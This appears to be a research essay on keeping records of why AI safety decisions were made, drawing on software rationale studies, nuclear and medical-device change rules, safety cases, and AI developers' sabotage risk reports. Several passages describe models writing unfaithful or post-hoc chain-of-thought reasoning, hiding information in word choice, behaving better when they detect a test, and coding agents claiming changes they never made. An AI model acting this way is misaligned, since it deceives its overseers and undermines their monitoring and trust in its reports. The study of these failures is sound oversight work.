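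The closest experiment tested AI agents rather than people. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026), an agent repeatedly adjusted the training of a small model that classifies signals from a scientific detector. A separate program kept each change that improved the model's score and discarded the rest. Some agents knew nothing about earlier trials, some saw a summary of them, and some saw both the summary and reasons for the failures. Each version had five runs of fifteen trials. The score was AUC, which measures how well the model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

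| What the agent knew about earlier trials | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.899 |
| A summary | 0.939 |
| A summary and reasons for failures | 0.941 |

All the runs started at about 0.89, so a summary of past trials helped a good deal, but the reasons added nothing that Wong considers meaningful. In a smaller test on a simpler model, agents given the reasons proposed rejected ideas again slightly more often than the other agents did. Wong suggests they may have fixated on the failures they read about, but the difference was one proposal in ten, which is too small to need explaining.

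This is a poor test of safety reasons because Wong's agents got a score after every trial. There is little need to know why an idea is bad when the score immediately shows that it is. An engineer who lets the reward function read the chain of thought may see the score improve, while any damage would appear much later, when a monitor no longer catches what it should. Recorded reasons should matter most when immediate feedback is misleading, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

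The older evidence applies better to some parts of the job than to others. Finding which safety arguments mention a setting is much like finding which parts of a program a change will affect, so the results of Bratthall and of Javed and Zdun probably apply, at least in direction, though the size of the effect is unknown. Falessi's students worked with two decisions on paper, whereas an AI company might have thousands of records, many of them out of date. Most of the students also had little industry experience. Professionals might need the reasons less, because they can guess them, or more, because their systems are too large for anyone to know well.

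The findings on revisiting decisions are harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace what a component does and test the effect of replacing it. Training is less predictable. Anthropic, for example, couldn't tell how its chain-of-thought error had affected the model's reasoning. A perfect record would have shown which safety arguments the error put in doubt, but someone would still have had to run new tests to find out whether those arguments held.

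An experiment on the first part of the job would be fairly cheap, since nobody would have to train a model. Wong proposes planting errors in logs of automated experiments and timing how quickly human reviewers find them with and without the full record. An AI company could do the same with its own engineers, using a batch of proposed configuration changes, a few of which undermine a documented safety argument. Half the engineers would get the rationale records, and the other half would get only the code and its history. The company would count how many of the planted changes and how many of the harmless ones each group stopped.

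## Why do teams stop keeping these records, and can AI systems write them?

Such an experiment would give the engineers finished records, but at a real company somebody has to write them first. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught designers to use QOC, and the designers stopped using it immediately.

About twelve software designers from one company spent twenty minutes learning the notation, then fifteen minutes planning the gas-jet safety device. One of them wrote on a whiteboard while the others called out ideas. They spent 31% of the discussion on the notation, more than on any other topic. Requirements such as safety and cost took up 29%, and the alternative designs took up 24%. They argued, for instance, over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion.

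The notation also changed what the group wrote down. Someone wanted to record that a year of software work might not be worth it for a contract of this size. QOC had no obvious place for that, so the group settled on the criterion "low development costs". That criterion would fit almost any project, and a later reader couldn't tell from it that the objection would disappear if the contract grew.

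Eight months later, seven of the designers gave further feedback. None had used QOC since or expected to. Five said they'd had no opportunity, and two thought it inappropriate for their work. They also complained that it took too long for the benefit it gave, that even small designs produced massive diagrams, and that they had no software for it. They mostly worked on new versions of existing packages, which they felt seldom called for a new design. People who modify existing software should benefit most from rationale records, but nobody had written any for these designers to read. Sutcliffe and Ryan suggest that a company may need to start with a library of records.

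The study was small, and its participants were beginners. Sutcliffe and Ryan attributed much of the talk about notation to its novelty, and no manager had pressed the designers to continue. Nearly all the designers used other design methods, so they weren't hostile to methods in general. The result is good evidence that a short course won't make record-keeping a habit, but much weaker evidence that engineers can't keep such records.

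### Exploring a problem and choosing an answer

In three studies of QOC, Simon Buckingham Shum and colleagues found that it helped designers who were exploring a poorly understood problem but distracted those working on a well-constrained one. This makes sense because a team that doesn't yet know what the questions are benefits from having to name them, whereas a team with three options and an agreed list of criteria can usually compare the options faster by talking.

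A release decision has parts of both kinds. By the time a company's leadership meets, there are usually few options (release, delay, or release to fewer people), and company policy has already set many of the criteria. A QOC diagram drawn at that meeting would mostly repeat what everyone there already knows.

The poorly understood questions come up earlier. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the drop in monitorability it had reported. There is no standard answer to how much monitorability a developer can give up, or what would make up for the loss, and a team that worked through the question in QOC might well find options it had missed. So QOC should probably be kept for a handful of open questions, months before the release meeting. At the other extreme, whoever added the engineer's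 line of configuration may have thought about it for a minute, and a sentence in the commit message would have been enough.

### The writer pays and somebody else benefits

Even a one-sentence record takes time and attention to write and keep current. Burge found many advocates for recording rationale, but also many reasons to expect that people won't do it. In 2008 it was still unclear whether the records would be useful enough to justify the effort of collecting them.

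Records could be worth writing for the company but not for the person who writes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record takes 20 minutes to write and that one record in forty later saves a colleague two working days, or 960 minutes. The average saving is 24 minutes per record, so the company saves slightly more time than it spends. But the writer spends 20 minutes on every record, often just before a deadline, and may have left before anyone benefits. The imbalance is worse for records of safety reasons, because when one prevents a bad change, nothing happens and nobody thinks to thank the writer.

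Version histories are consistent with this. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding by Imtiaz and colleagues that about 44% of commit messages leave out either what changed or why.

AI products have the same gap. A coding agent sends its model long instructions and tool descriptions with each user's request, and these affect how the model edits code and when it asks for permission. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) captured these instructions from 1,886 releases of five agents. Four of the agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have public code, so the researchers could look for the reasons behind the revisions. Only 48% of the changes they examined came with a direct explanation. The companies may have the other reasons in private documents, but outside developers who want to modify these agents can't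 read them.

### Records that engineers kept

Engineers at an international aerospace company did better, and by 2007 they were regularly using DRed, an editor based on IBIS, according to *Evaluation of How DRed Design Rationale Is Interpreted* (Aurisicchio, Gourtovaia and colleagues, 2007). Designers fill in its charts while they are still deliberating. Colours and shapes show the status of each item, which helps designers trace the knock-on effects of revoking a decision.

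DRed is less strict than the notations that Sutcliffe and Ryan's group struggled with. It has one kind of link, a plain arrow, and a designer can easily change an item from one type to another. If a group disagrees about what to call "handling power failure", it can pick a label and correct it later without delaying the work. Early research suggested that DRed records contained more solutions, and more arguments about them, than the company's standard reports.

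Nobody seems to have tested why the tool caught on there, but the company's circumstances probably helped. Its designers already had to write a report after each design task, averaging about eight pages and including a section on alternative solutions, so DRed could replace part of that work. Aerospace engineers also go back to earlier designs often, so the people who write records have a good chance of needing one. AI developers are similar in both respects, since they already write long safety documents and the same groups tend to train one model after another. However, the evidence that DRed helps designers was still largely informal in 2007, and Aurisicchio and colleagues worked at the Cambridge centre that built it.

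The team also found that design rationale is harder to record after the work is finished. For an experiment, a researcher converted four finished reports into DRed charts. Although the team had picked reports with thorough documentation, the conversion was slow and difficult because the researcher had to understand each design and work out which issue each proposed solution had addressed.

### Can a language model fill in the reasons?

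A language model can now do some of that reconstruction with little human effort, if somebody wrote the reasons down somewhere. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes to five popular Java projects. One project dropped support for a network feature without explaining why in the commit message. The reason, a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, was in the code's documentation and two discussion threads, one of which also listed workarounds the developers had considered.

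Their tool, Argus, uses a language model to search all these places for sentences about a change's goal, the need for it and the alternatives. In a test on 50 changes, it found 93.2% of them, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were correct, so a reader would still have to sort through the results. Twelve programmers found its summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. An AI company could already run a similar tool on its own chat logs and design documents.

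Zhou and colleagues gave language models a harder task in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*. They collected 100 decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub, gave five models each problem and the decision people had reached, and asked for the arguments behind it. They then compared the models' arguments with those human experts had given. Precision is the share of a model's arguments that matched a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the model produced.

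| How the models worked | Precision | Recall | Misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple request | 27.8% | 62.7% | 3.2% |
| Step-by-step analysis of pros and cons | 23.7% | 68.4% | 2.3% |
| Five agents with separate roles | 26.7% | 71.5% | 1.6% |

The precision is low mainly because the experts hadn't mentioned 64% to 69% of the arguments, though Zhou and colleagues judged these correct and helpful. This is a good result for somebody trying to understand a design.

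This is a problem for checking a later change, because an argument can be true of a design without having been a reason for it. For example, a model asked years later to explain the engineer's chain-of-thought setting might suggest that shorter inputs make scoring cheaper. If the price of computing then falls, a reviewer will think the case for the setting has weakened, even though nobody chose it to save money. The model may also miss the real reason. Even the best method missed more than a quarter of the experts' arguments. Only 16% of the rationales produced by a simple request mentioned any weakness in the chosen design.

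The models in this study, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are out of date, and current ones would surely produce better arguments. Some of the extra arguments may also have influenced the experts, who didn't write them down. But even a better model can't deduce from the problem and the decision alone that someone made a promise to a customer, or that people had a motive they kept out of writing for legal or political reasons.

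A reason written after the decision can still be useful, because a safety justification needs to be sound today, whatever its history. If a model proposes a good reason for the engineer's setting, and a safety researcher checks it and agrees, the company can rely on it from then on. But it isn't evidence of what the original team knew or why they rejected the other options. A record should therefore include the date of each reason and whether it was written at the time of the decision or reconstructed later.

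### Recording an agent's reasons as it works

When a coding agent makes the change, recording the reasons at the time might take almost no extra work. Stetsenko (2026) argues in *Lore* that an agent has already weighed the constraints and alternatives by the time it finishes, so it can put them in the commit message and people only have to review them. The proposed format has labelled lines for constraints, rejected options, instructions to later editors, and what the author did and didn't test. In one example, a program deliberately catches a wide range of login errors because another service reports expired sessions inconsistently. The commit message includes an instruction not to narrow the range without checking how that service behaves.

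Stetsenko has so far only proposed an experiment, in which two teams would work on the same project for six months. Stetsenko also concedes that people may approve poor records without reading them properly, and that a tidy format doesn't make a record trustworthy.

The agent may also have lost its reasons before it writes the message. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent's software compresses the earlier work. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) followed one coding agent's decision through several methods of compression. With methods that kept the agent's own words, the agent reached the relevant code with its plan intact in 48% to 70% of cases, compared with 23% to 33% for methods that kept a digest or a summary. With one method, the agent could see that it had read a particular file but not what it had concluded from it.

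In another version, the agent lost the passage that stated its decision but still continued in the same direction in 40 of 70 runs. Its later remarks and actions, which the software had kept, implied the plan. This helps the agent finish the task but makes the record less reliable, because the agent is inferring its reasons from its own behaviour and may report them as confidently as reasons it remembers. Although the study covers a single case, it would be safer for an agent to write down each reason when it makes the decision than when it commits the code.

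*TraceCoder* (2026) describes a way to rely less on the agent's own account. Coding agents write, test and fix code, and normally discard the history of those attempts. TraceCoder stores each test failure that led to a revision, along with the piece of code the agent revised. A test failure is much easier to verify than the agent's explanation of its code. But many safety choices, probably including the engineer's setting, never show up as a failed test.

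*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) suggests that agents running experiments should be allowed to commit a change only if it is tied to a hypothesis they formed beforehand. Since an agent hasn't seen the result when it forms the hypothesis, it can't tailor its reason to fit. The rule would suit AI training quite well, since much of that work is trying a change and keeping it if a score goes up.

Agents already describe what they changed fairly reliably. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The 1.7% figure is rough, because the automatic measure missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. When the researchers classified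 faulty descriptions by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes that hadn't been made. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared agents with people and found little difference. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did, but their pull request summaries matched slightly worse.

A reviewer can catch a false description by reading the code, but a false reason is harder to catch because the code may still match what the agent said it would be.

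If people are making the decision, an AI system can ask them for their reasons. Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, built an assistant that questions engineers before coding starts, challenges their assumptions and drafts the decision records. In a largely automatic evaluation, another model judged that the drafts matched real records fairly well. The system also produced 85.6 links between documents, compared with 15.8 in a conventional workflow, but it is designed to create links, so the count is weak evidence that they are the right ones. It is also unclear whether busy engineers would keep answering the questions.

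With this kind of tool, the effort of recording decisions goes into answering questions instead of writing. Kasibatla and colleagues regard the interruption as useful because it keeps programmers engaged when they might otherwise approve an agent's plan without scrutiny. Aporia also ties each decision to a specification of how the code should behave, so the programmer can check the code against it. Part of the work of making a good record is thinking through the decision, and a company that automates this thinking may end up with thousands of fluent records of decisions that nobody really considered.

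### Does the stated reason match the real one?

An agent writes its chain of thought while making a decision, with no extra work, and usually mentions options it then drops. These properties suit a rationale record, but the written reasoning may not match what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe several ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. Writing may help the model compute even though the words don't reflect the computation. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words.

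Researchers have found clear cases of unfaithful written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other work, models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. But written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

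That gives some grounds for trusting an agent's notes on a hard design problem, but fewer problems are hard for newer models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without a chain of thought, and has substantially more control over what it writes there. Davies and Bearman also read the model's system card as suggesting less faithful reasoning in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in tests of its models, though less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind's safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness, and no leading developer publishes a full set of tests for it. Even faithful notes can be hard to read. When OpenAI published an account of misbehaving agents, it put plain-language interpretations next to excerpts from their reasoning.

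Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in a way that comes close to what a rationale record is for. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another model, then predicts what the first model will say about a slightly different patient. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

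NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG, or normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the explanation has removed a fifth of the errors and the score is 0.2. Someone who checks a design change against an old reason makes a similar prediction about whether the decision would have been different in the new circumstances.

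The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more helpful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. So an agent that makes a design choice would probably record the reasons better than a second model that reads the code afterwards.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough to mislead every observer. For the leading models, the rate was roughly one in fourteen, which is high for a record that safety depends on. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader of the first explanation would have recorded a rule about inaction that didn't govern the model's choice.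 However, the questions were simple two-way choices and developers have since replaced the models, so the rate for design decisions by current agents could be quite different.

A company could use the same method on individual records. Suppose an agent writes that it kept the chain of thought out of a reward function because monitors rely on the chain of thought. The company can run the agent again on a copy of the project that has no monitors. If the agent makes the same choice, its stated reason was at best a partial explanation. The company can't run this test on an engineer who has left, but it can run it on an agent if it has kept the version of the model that made the choice.

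## How do nuclear power, medical devices and safety cases handle later changes?

The operator of an American nuclear plant has to compare a change with the plant's safety analysis, and write down the result, before changing equipment or a procedure that the analysis describes. Software teams, by contrast, can usually ignore a recorded reason, however accurate it is. Makers of medical devices can agree on some future changes with their regulator in advance. Engineers in several industries also keep a written safety argument, called a safety case, which they can trace through when something changes. Model developers could borrow from all three practices, but may lack some of the conditions that make them work.

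### Nuclear power: eight questions before a change

Every US nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the calculations showing that its equipment would handle them. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator may depart from that report without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of the rule, defines a change as anything that affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how it does it, or an evaluation showing that it will work. Something that affects only a calculation can therefore count as a change.

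The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are conditions written into the licence, or if the answer to any of eight questions is yes.

A change at Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut shows how the questions work. To refuel a reactor, workers move some or all of its fuel into a pool of water, which must carry away the heat that used fuel still gives off. According to *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, reported in 1993 that Unit 1 had operated outside its design bases during refuelling. One issue was how much of the core the company had moved to the pool. By July 1995, the company had asked the NRC for permission to move the whole core routinely.

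The table puts that change through today's questions. The answers are only illustrative, since real ones would need the plant's own figures.

| Would the change… | Moving the whole core instead of part of it |
|---|---|
| make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | Possibly. Workers lift more fuel, so they have more chances to drop some. |
| make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | Possibly. The pool's cooling system has to work harder. |
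| make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse? | Probably not. Dropping one bundle of fuel does about as much harm as before. |
| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Possibly. If the cooling fails, the pool heats up faster. |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Probably not, if the report already covers dropped fuel and an overheated pool. |
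| make a malfunction with a new result possible? | Yes, if the failure of one pump could now overheat the pool and couldn't before. |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Probably not, if the water still keeps the fuel's metal casing cool. |
| depart from the report's method of evaluation? | No, if engineers repeat the same heat calculation with more fuel. Yes, if they switch to a more lenient method that the NRC hasn't approved for this use. |

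A single yes means that the NRC has to agree to the change before the operator makes it, but not that the change is dangerous. The operator can't offset a yes with an improvement elsewhere, as it could with a weighted score.

If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change didn't need an amendment. It must also send the NRC a summary of such evaluations at least every two years. It must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, so an engineer can still find the explanation decades later.

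The next change is compared with the safety report as revised for earlier changes. This keeps the check up to date, but it may also let several minimal increases add up. The older rule required a plant to get approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC, 1999). The Commission then asked its staff for a looser version that would allow minimal increases.

### When the safety report is wrong

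These questions are useful only if the safety report is accurate. At Millstone Unit 1, Northeast Utilities found errors and omissions in the report. The company's procedure for updating the report wouldn't have kept it accurate even if staff had followed the procedure precisely, and they didn't fully understand how the licensing and design documents related to each other.

The NRC then looked at other plants and found many discrepancies in the safety reports of several. Both the plants and the NRC had trouble finding the relevant documents. NRC staff had approved some actions based on information in documents that the plants were free to change. Thompson reports that few of the problems across the industry mattered much for safety, although inspectors found significant ones at Northeast's plants.

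The reviews also showed that the rule covers only what the safety report describes. Older plants tended to have less detailed reports, so their operators could change more without answering the questions. An AI company under a similar rule would have a reason to publish shorter system cards.

Correcting the documents took extensive work, and all three Millstone units went through an extended shutdown. *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that the owner re-established the design and licensing bases of 88 systems at that unit. The NRC also ordered an independent check. The contractor, Sargent & Lundy, spent about 160,000 engineering hours on it, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person. It examined 15 of the systems in detail and reviewed about 300 past changes. NRC inspectors spent another 12,000 hours overseeing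 the work.

By late May 1998 the contractor had found 18 departures from the design or licensing bases and 580 smaller errors, such as drawings that didn't quite match the plant. None of the 18 departures would have stopped a system from performing its function. These findings suggest that the owner had done its own review well, but they don't show how many errors there were before that review.

Millstone was an extreme case, but many other plants had lost some of their design records. An earlier NRC survey, *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs*, found that many utilities had started to rebuild theirs without a clear consensus on what the new documents should include or what to do about missing ones. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says that plants typically lose their design basis through inadequate configuration control, which means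 they didn't make sure the documents matched the plant.

A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its owner has time to recover the cost of reconstructing the reasons behind its design. An AI model may have a successor within months, and few companies would spend years doing this for a model they were about to retire. But developers can reuse training code and environments, along with any mistakes in them, for the next model. Anthropic's chain-of-thought error, for example, affected several models. It therefore makes more sense to attach the reasons to the code than to the model.

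A developer would find some of the eight questions hard to answer. Several compare the frequency or consequences of accidents before and after the change, so answering them requires a fairly good estimate of the original risk. Anthropic describes sabotage risk in phrases such as "very low", and it would be hard to say whether a new training environment had raised that risk by more than a minimal amount. The answer to the question about new types of accident would nearly always be yes for a substantially more capable model, because it could nearly always do some kind of harm that its predecessor couldn't. The questions would therefore work better for changes to an existing model, such as a new system prompt or a looser classifier, than for deciding whether to release a new one.

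The question about methods might transfer best to AI, because developers often replace their tests. If a company changes the model and the test together, a better score may come from either change. The company could separate the two effects by running the old and new tests on the same model at least once.

The NRC now thinks its version of that question is too strict. In July 2026 it proposed letting plants change some methods of analysis without prior approval if they follow an approved programme for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the present rule can require an amendment just because a better tool differs from the one in the safety report. The proposal would also let plants use numerical risk estimates, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal. The public had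 until the end of August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman told Power Magazine that the agency was aiming to have the commissioners review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Medical devices: agreeing the changes in advance

The nuclear rule applies once somebody proposes a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers of AI-enabled devices describe future changes in their original application, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely impact.

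The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. The guidance also describes when a change still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that such guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties.

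In this invented example, a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan covers retraining the software on images from two new types of scanner. Each new version must detect at least 92% of the strokes in a locked set of scans, raise a false alarm on no more than 8% of the healthy ones, and do no worse than before on images from the old scanners. If a version fails any of these tests, hospitals keep the old one. If the company later wants the software to find tumours too, the plan doesn't apply, because nobody assessed that use.

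The company has to choose the 92% before it knows how the new version will perform. If the result is disappointing, the company will find it much harder to argue for 90% after the regulator has agreed to 92% than to settle on 90% in an internal meeting. To write the plan, the company also has to think about what could go wrong while it can still easily change the design.

AI developers could use the same approach for their classifiers. For example, Anthropic has accepted that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests. A plan could let the safeguards team loosen the classifiers as long as the new version still stops an agreed share of a fixed set of attacks. The team could then make these changes quickly, while changes outside the plan would need a new decision from whoever approved it.

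A plan of this kind would be much less useful for training the next model. The maker of the stroke software knows what the next version is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model often finds out what it can do only after training it. The questions in a locked test may also leak into the training data, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which stroke software can't do.

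Anthropic made something close to such a plan when it specified which future models its 2025 sabotage assessment would cover. But it set that scope itself, without needing the kind of approval a device maker must get from the FDA.

### Safety cases: tracing a challenge through the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. It has since spread to fields such as aviation, cars and health care. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and other context go at the side.

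Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, use these links to work out what a change affects. They drew partly on conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble spotting the indirect effects of a change in long written documents. Many of those documents also left their assumptions unstated. The method has five steps:

1. Notice that something may have undermined the safety case.
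2. Find the evidence, context or requirement in the diagram that it challenges.
3. Follow the links from that item to the claims it may affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument, and check whether the repair would damage another part of it.
5. Repair the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

The paper's main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case includes the claim that the computer responds in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Later, someone discovers a flaw in the tool used for the analysis.

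The engineer crosses out the analysis results and follows the link up to the claim they supported. The claim of 2.7 seconds no longer has evidence, which may also weaken the claim of less than 5 seconds. But the tests still support that second claim by a wide margin. The engineer could therefore accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, find a different kind of evidence, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think repeating the analysis is probably best. When doing so, the engineer has to preserve the assumption, recorded beside the analysis, that the times for individual instructions are correct. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer changes the claim of 2.7 seconds and keeps the claim of less than 5 seconds.

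Two features protected that claim. The first was the gap between the measured time and the limit, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The second was the use of two different kinds of evidence, analysis and tests, so a fault in one did not undermine the other.

Anthropic's two arguments about covert plans in Mythos Preview were not fully independent, because both assumed that the reward function had not trained the model to tidy up its chain of thought. A GSN diagram that attached this assumption to both claims would have shown that an error in it could weaken both arguments.

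A change in context can have wider effects than a change in evidence, because an assumption applies to every claim below the point where it enters the argument. If Anthropic gave more customers access to Mythos Preview, for example, every claim that depended on limited access would need review, even though the model and its test results were unchanged.

People's habits can also undermine an assumption without anyone deciding to change anything. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The same could happen to staff who review alerts from an AI monitoring system, and a version history would not record this change in behavior.

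Once engineers have noticed a challenge, the method deliberately marks everything the challenge might affect. An engineer then decides which marked items are actually affected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the rest of the damage. The written evaluation in the nuclear rule has much the same purpose.

The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that companies still update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and that existing methods mark too many items as affected by a change. Safety case diagrams also leave out some links between pieces of evidence, for example when several evaluations of a model all use the same early snapshot. If that snapshot turns out to be unrepresentative, an engineer may reject one result but keep the others.

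A safety case defends a single claim and usually omits the options that the designers rejected, whereas a QOC diagram compares the options for each question. The engineer with the faulty timing tool can see which claims are in doubt, but not whether the designers considered a faster processor or a simpler program. Knowing this would help at the fourth step, when somebody has to choose a repair. A company that keeps a safety case might therefore still want short records of the rejected options for the few decisions that the most claims depend on.

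### Safety cases for AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case for an AI model would need frequent revision, because the model, its safeguards and its users keep changing. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* proposes updating safety cases automatically.

Some updating can clearly be automated. If a claim depends on a classifier stopping 95% of a fixed set of attacks, a program can repeat the test every night and flag the claim when the result drops. Kelly and McDermid's software follows the links but leaves an engineer to judge which effects are real, because they don't think a tool can decide this mechanically. A current language model could probably make a useful first attempt at that judgement. Automatic updating is much harder for claims that lack a good measurement, such as the claim that a model isn't hiding its reasoning,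 which no nightly test can establish.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, object, more basically, that most research on safety cases for AI concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. The argument is, in effect, that the model is safe because its developer tested it and couldn't find a serious problem. In other industries, a safety case starts at the beginning of development and lasts until the system goes out of use. They point out that nobody accepts an aircraft as safe merely because it didn't crash in tests, and that the case for it also depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development.

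They also found faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. One published example puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. After a change, an engineer with a new test result would need that explanation to judge whether the claim still holds.

The comparison with aircraft is a little unfair to AI developers. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear before they build it, but nobody can yet predict from a training plan whether a model will deceive people, so AI developers have to rely heavily on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from other industries may not suit AI. Their sample safety case covers data filtering, training and monitoring, but it often has only "X%" where its evidence should give a figure.

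If a safety case consists only of test results from a finished model, an engineer who edits the training code won't find anything in it about that code. A case that covered training might include the claim that no reward function reads the chain of thought, with a list of the environments checked. Anyone who added an environment would then have to add it to the list. The list would also need an owner, and if Redwood Research's guess about Anthropic is right, nobody there had that job.

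## What reasons do AI developers write down when they release a model?

Outsiders can read only what a developer publishes, so they would never see its internal list of training environments. In February 2026 Anthropic explained why it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work, and in April it revised that argument for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can compare the two documents to see which reasons Anthropic kept and whether it explained what happened to the others. This comparison covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might do better or worse.

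### The policy behind the documents

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these arguments, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later take on. They and two internal reviewers signed it, so a later reader knows whom to ask, but the April update has no named authors.

Anthropic introduced these duties in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports*, the new version added regular risk reports, review by outside experts and a public roadmap for safety work. Under a rule quoted in the system card for Mythos Preview, if Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects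 the report's analysis. The word "significantly" leaves more room for interpretation than the nuclear rule's eight questions.

Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic reaches its conclusions. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card, says the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The card gives some background to the change, and Anthropic's February report suggests one likely reason for it. A threshold isn't much use when tests can't show whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic wrote in the report that it was getting harder to show with concrete tests that a model could not automate AI research. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal test suite.

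But the change makes later checks harder. A fixed threshold works like the minimum score in the web-access example, while an overall assessment can let one consideration offset another, so a later reader needs the whole argument to check the decision. Version 3.0 kept at least one threshold, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

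### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The February argument about Opus 4.6 had four main claims. First, Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals. Second, Anthropic's tests had found no sign of such goals. Third, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Fourth, the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make it hard for it to do serious damage with the safeguards in place.

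In April, Anthropic reorganized this material around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. The new order is easier to follow, but a reader who wants to know what happened to, say, the third claim has to search for it.

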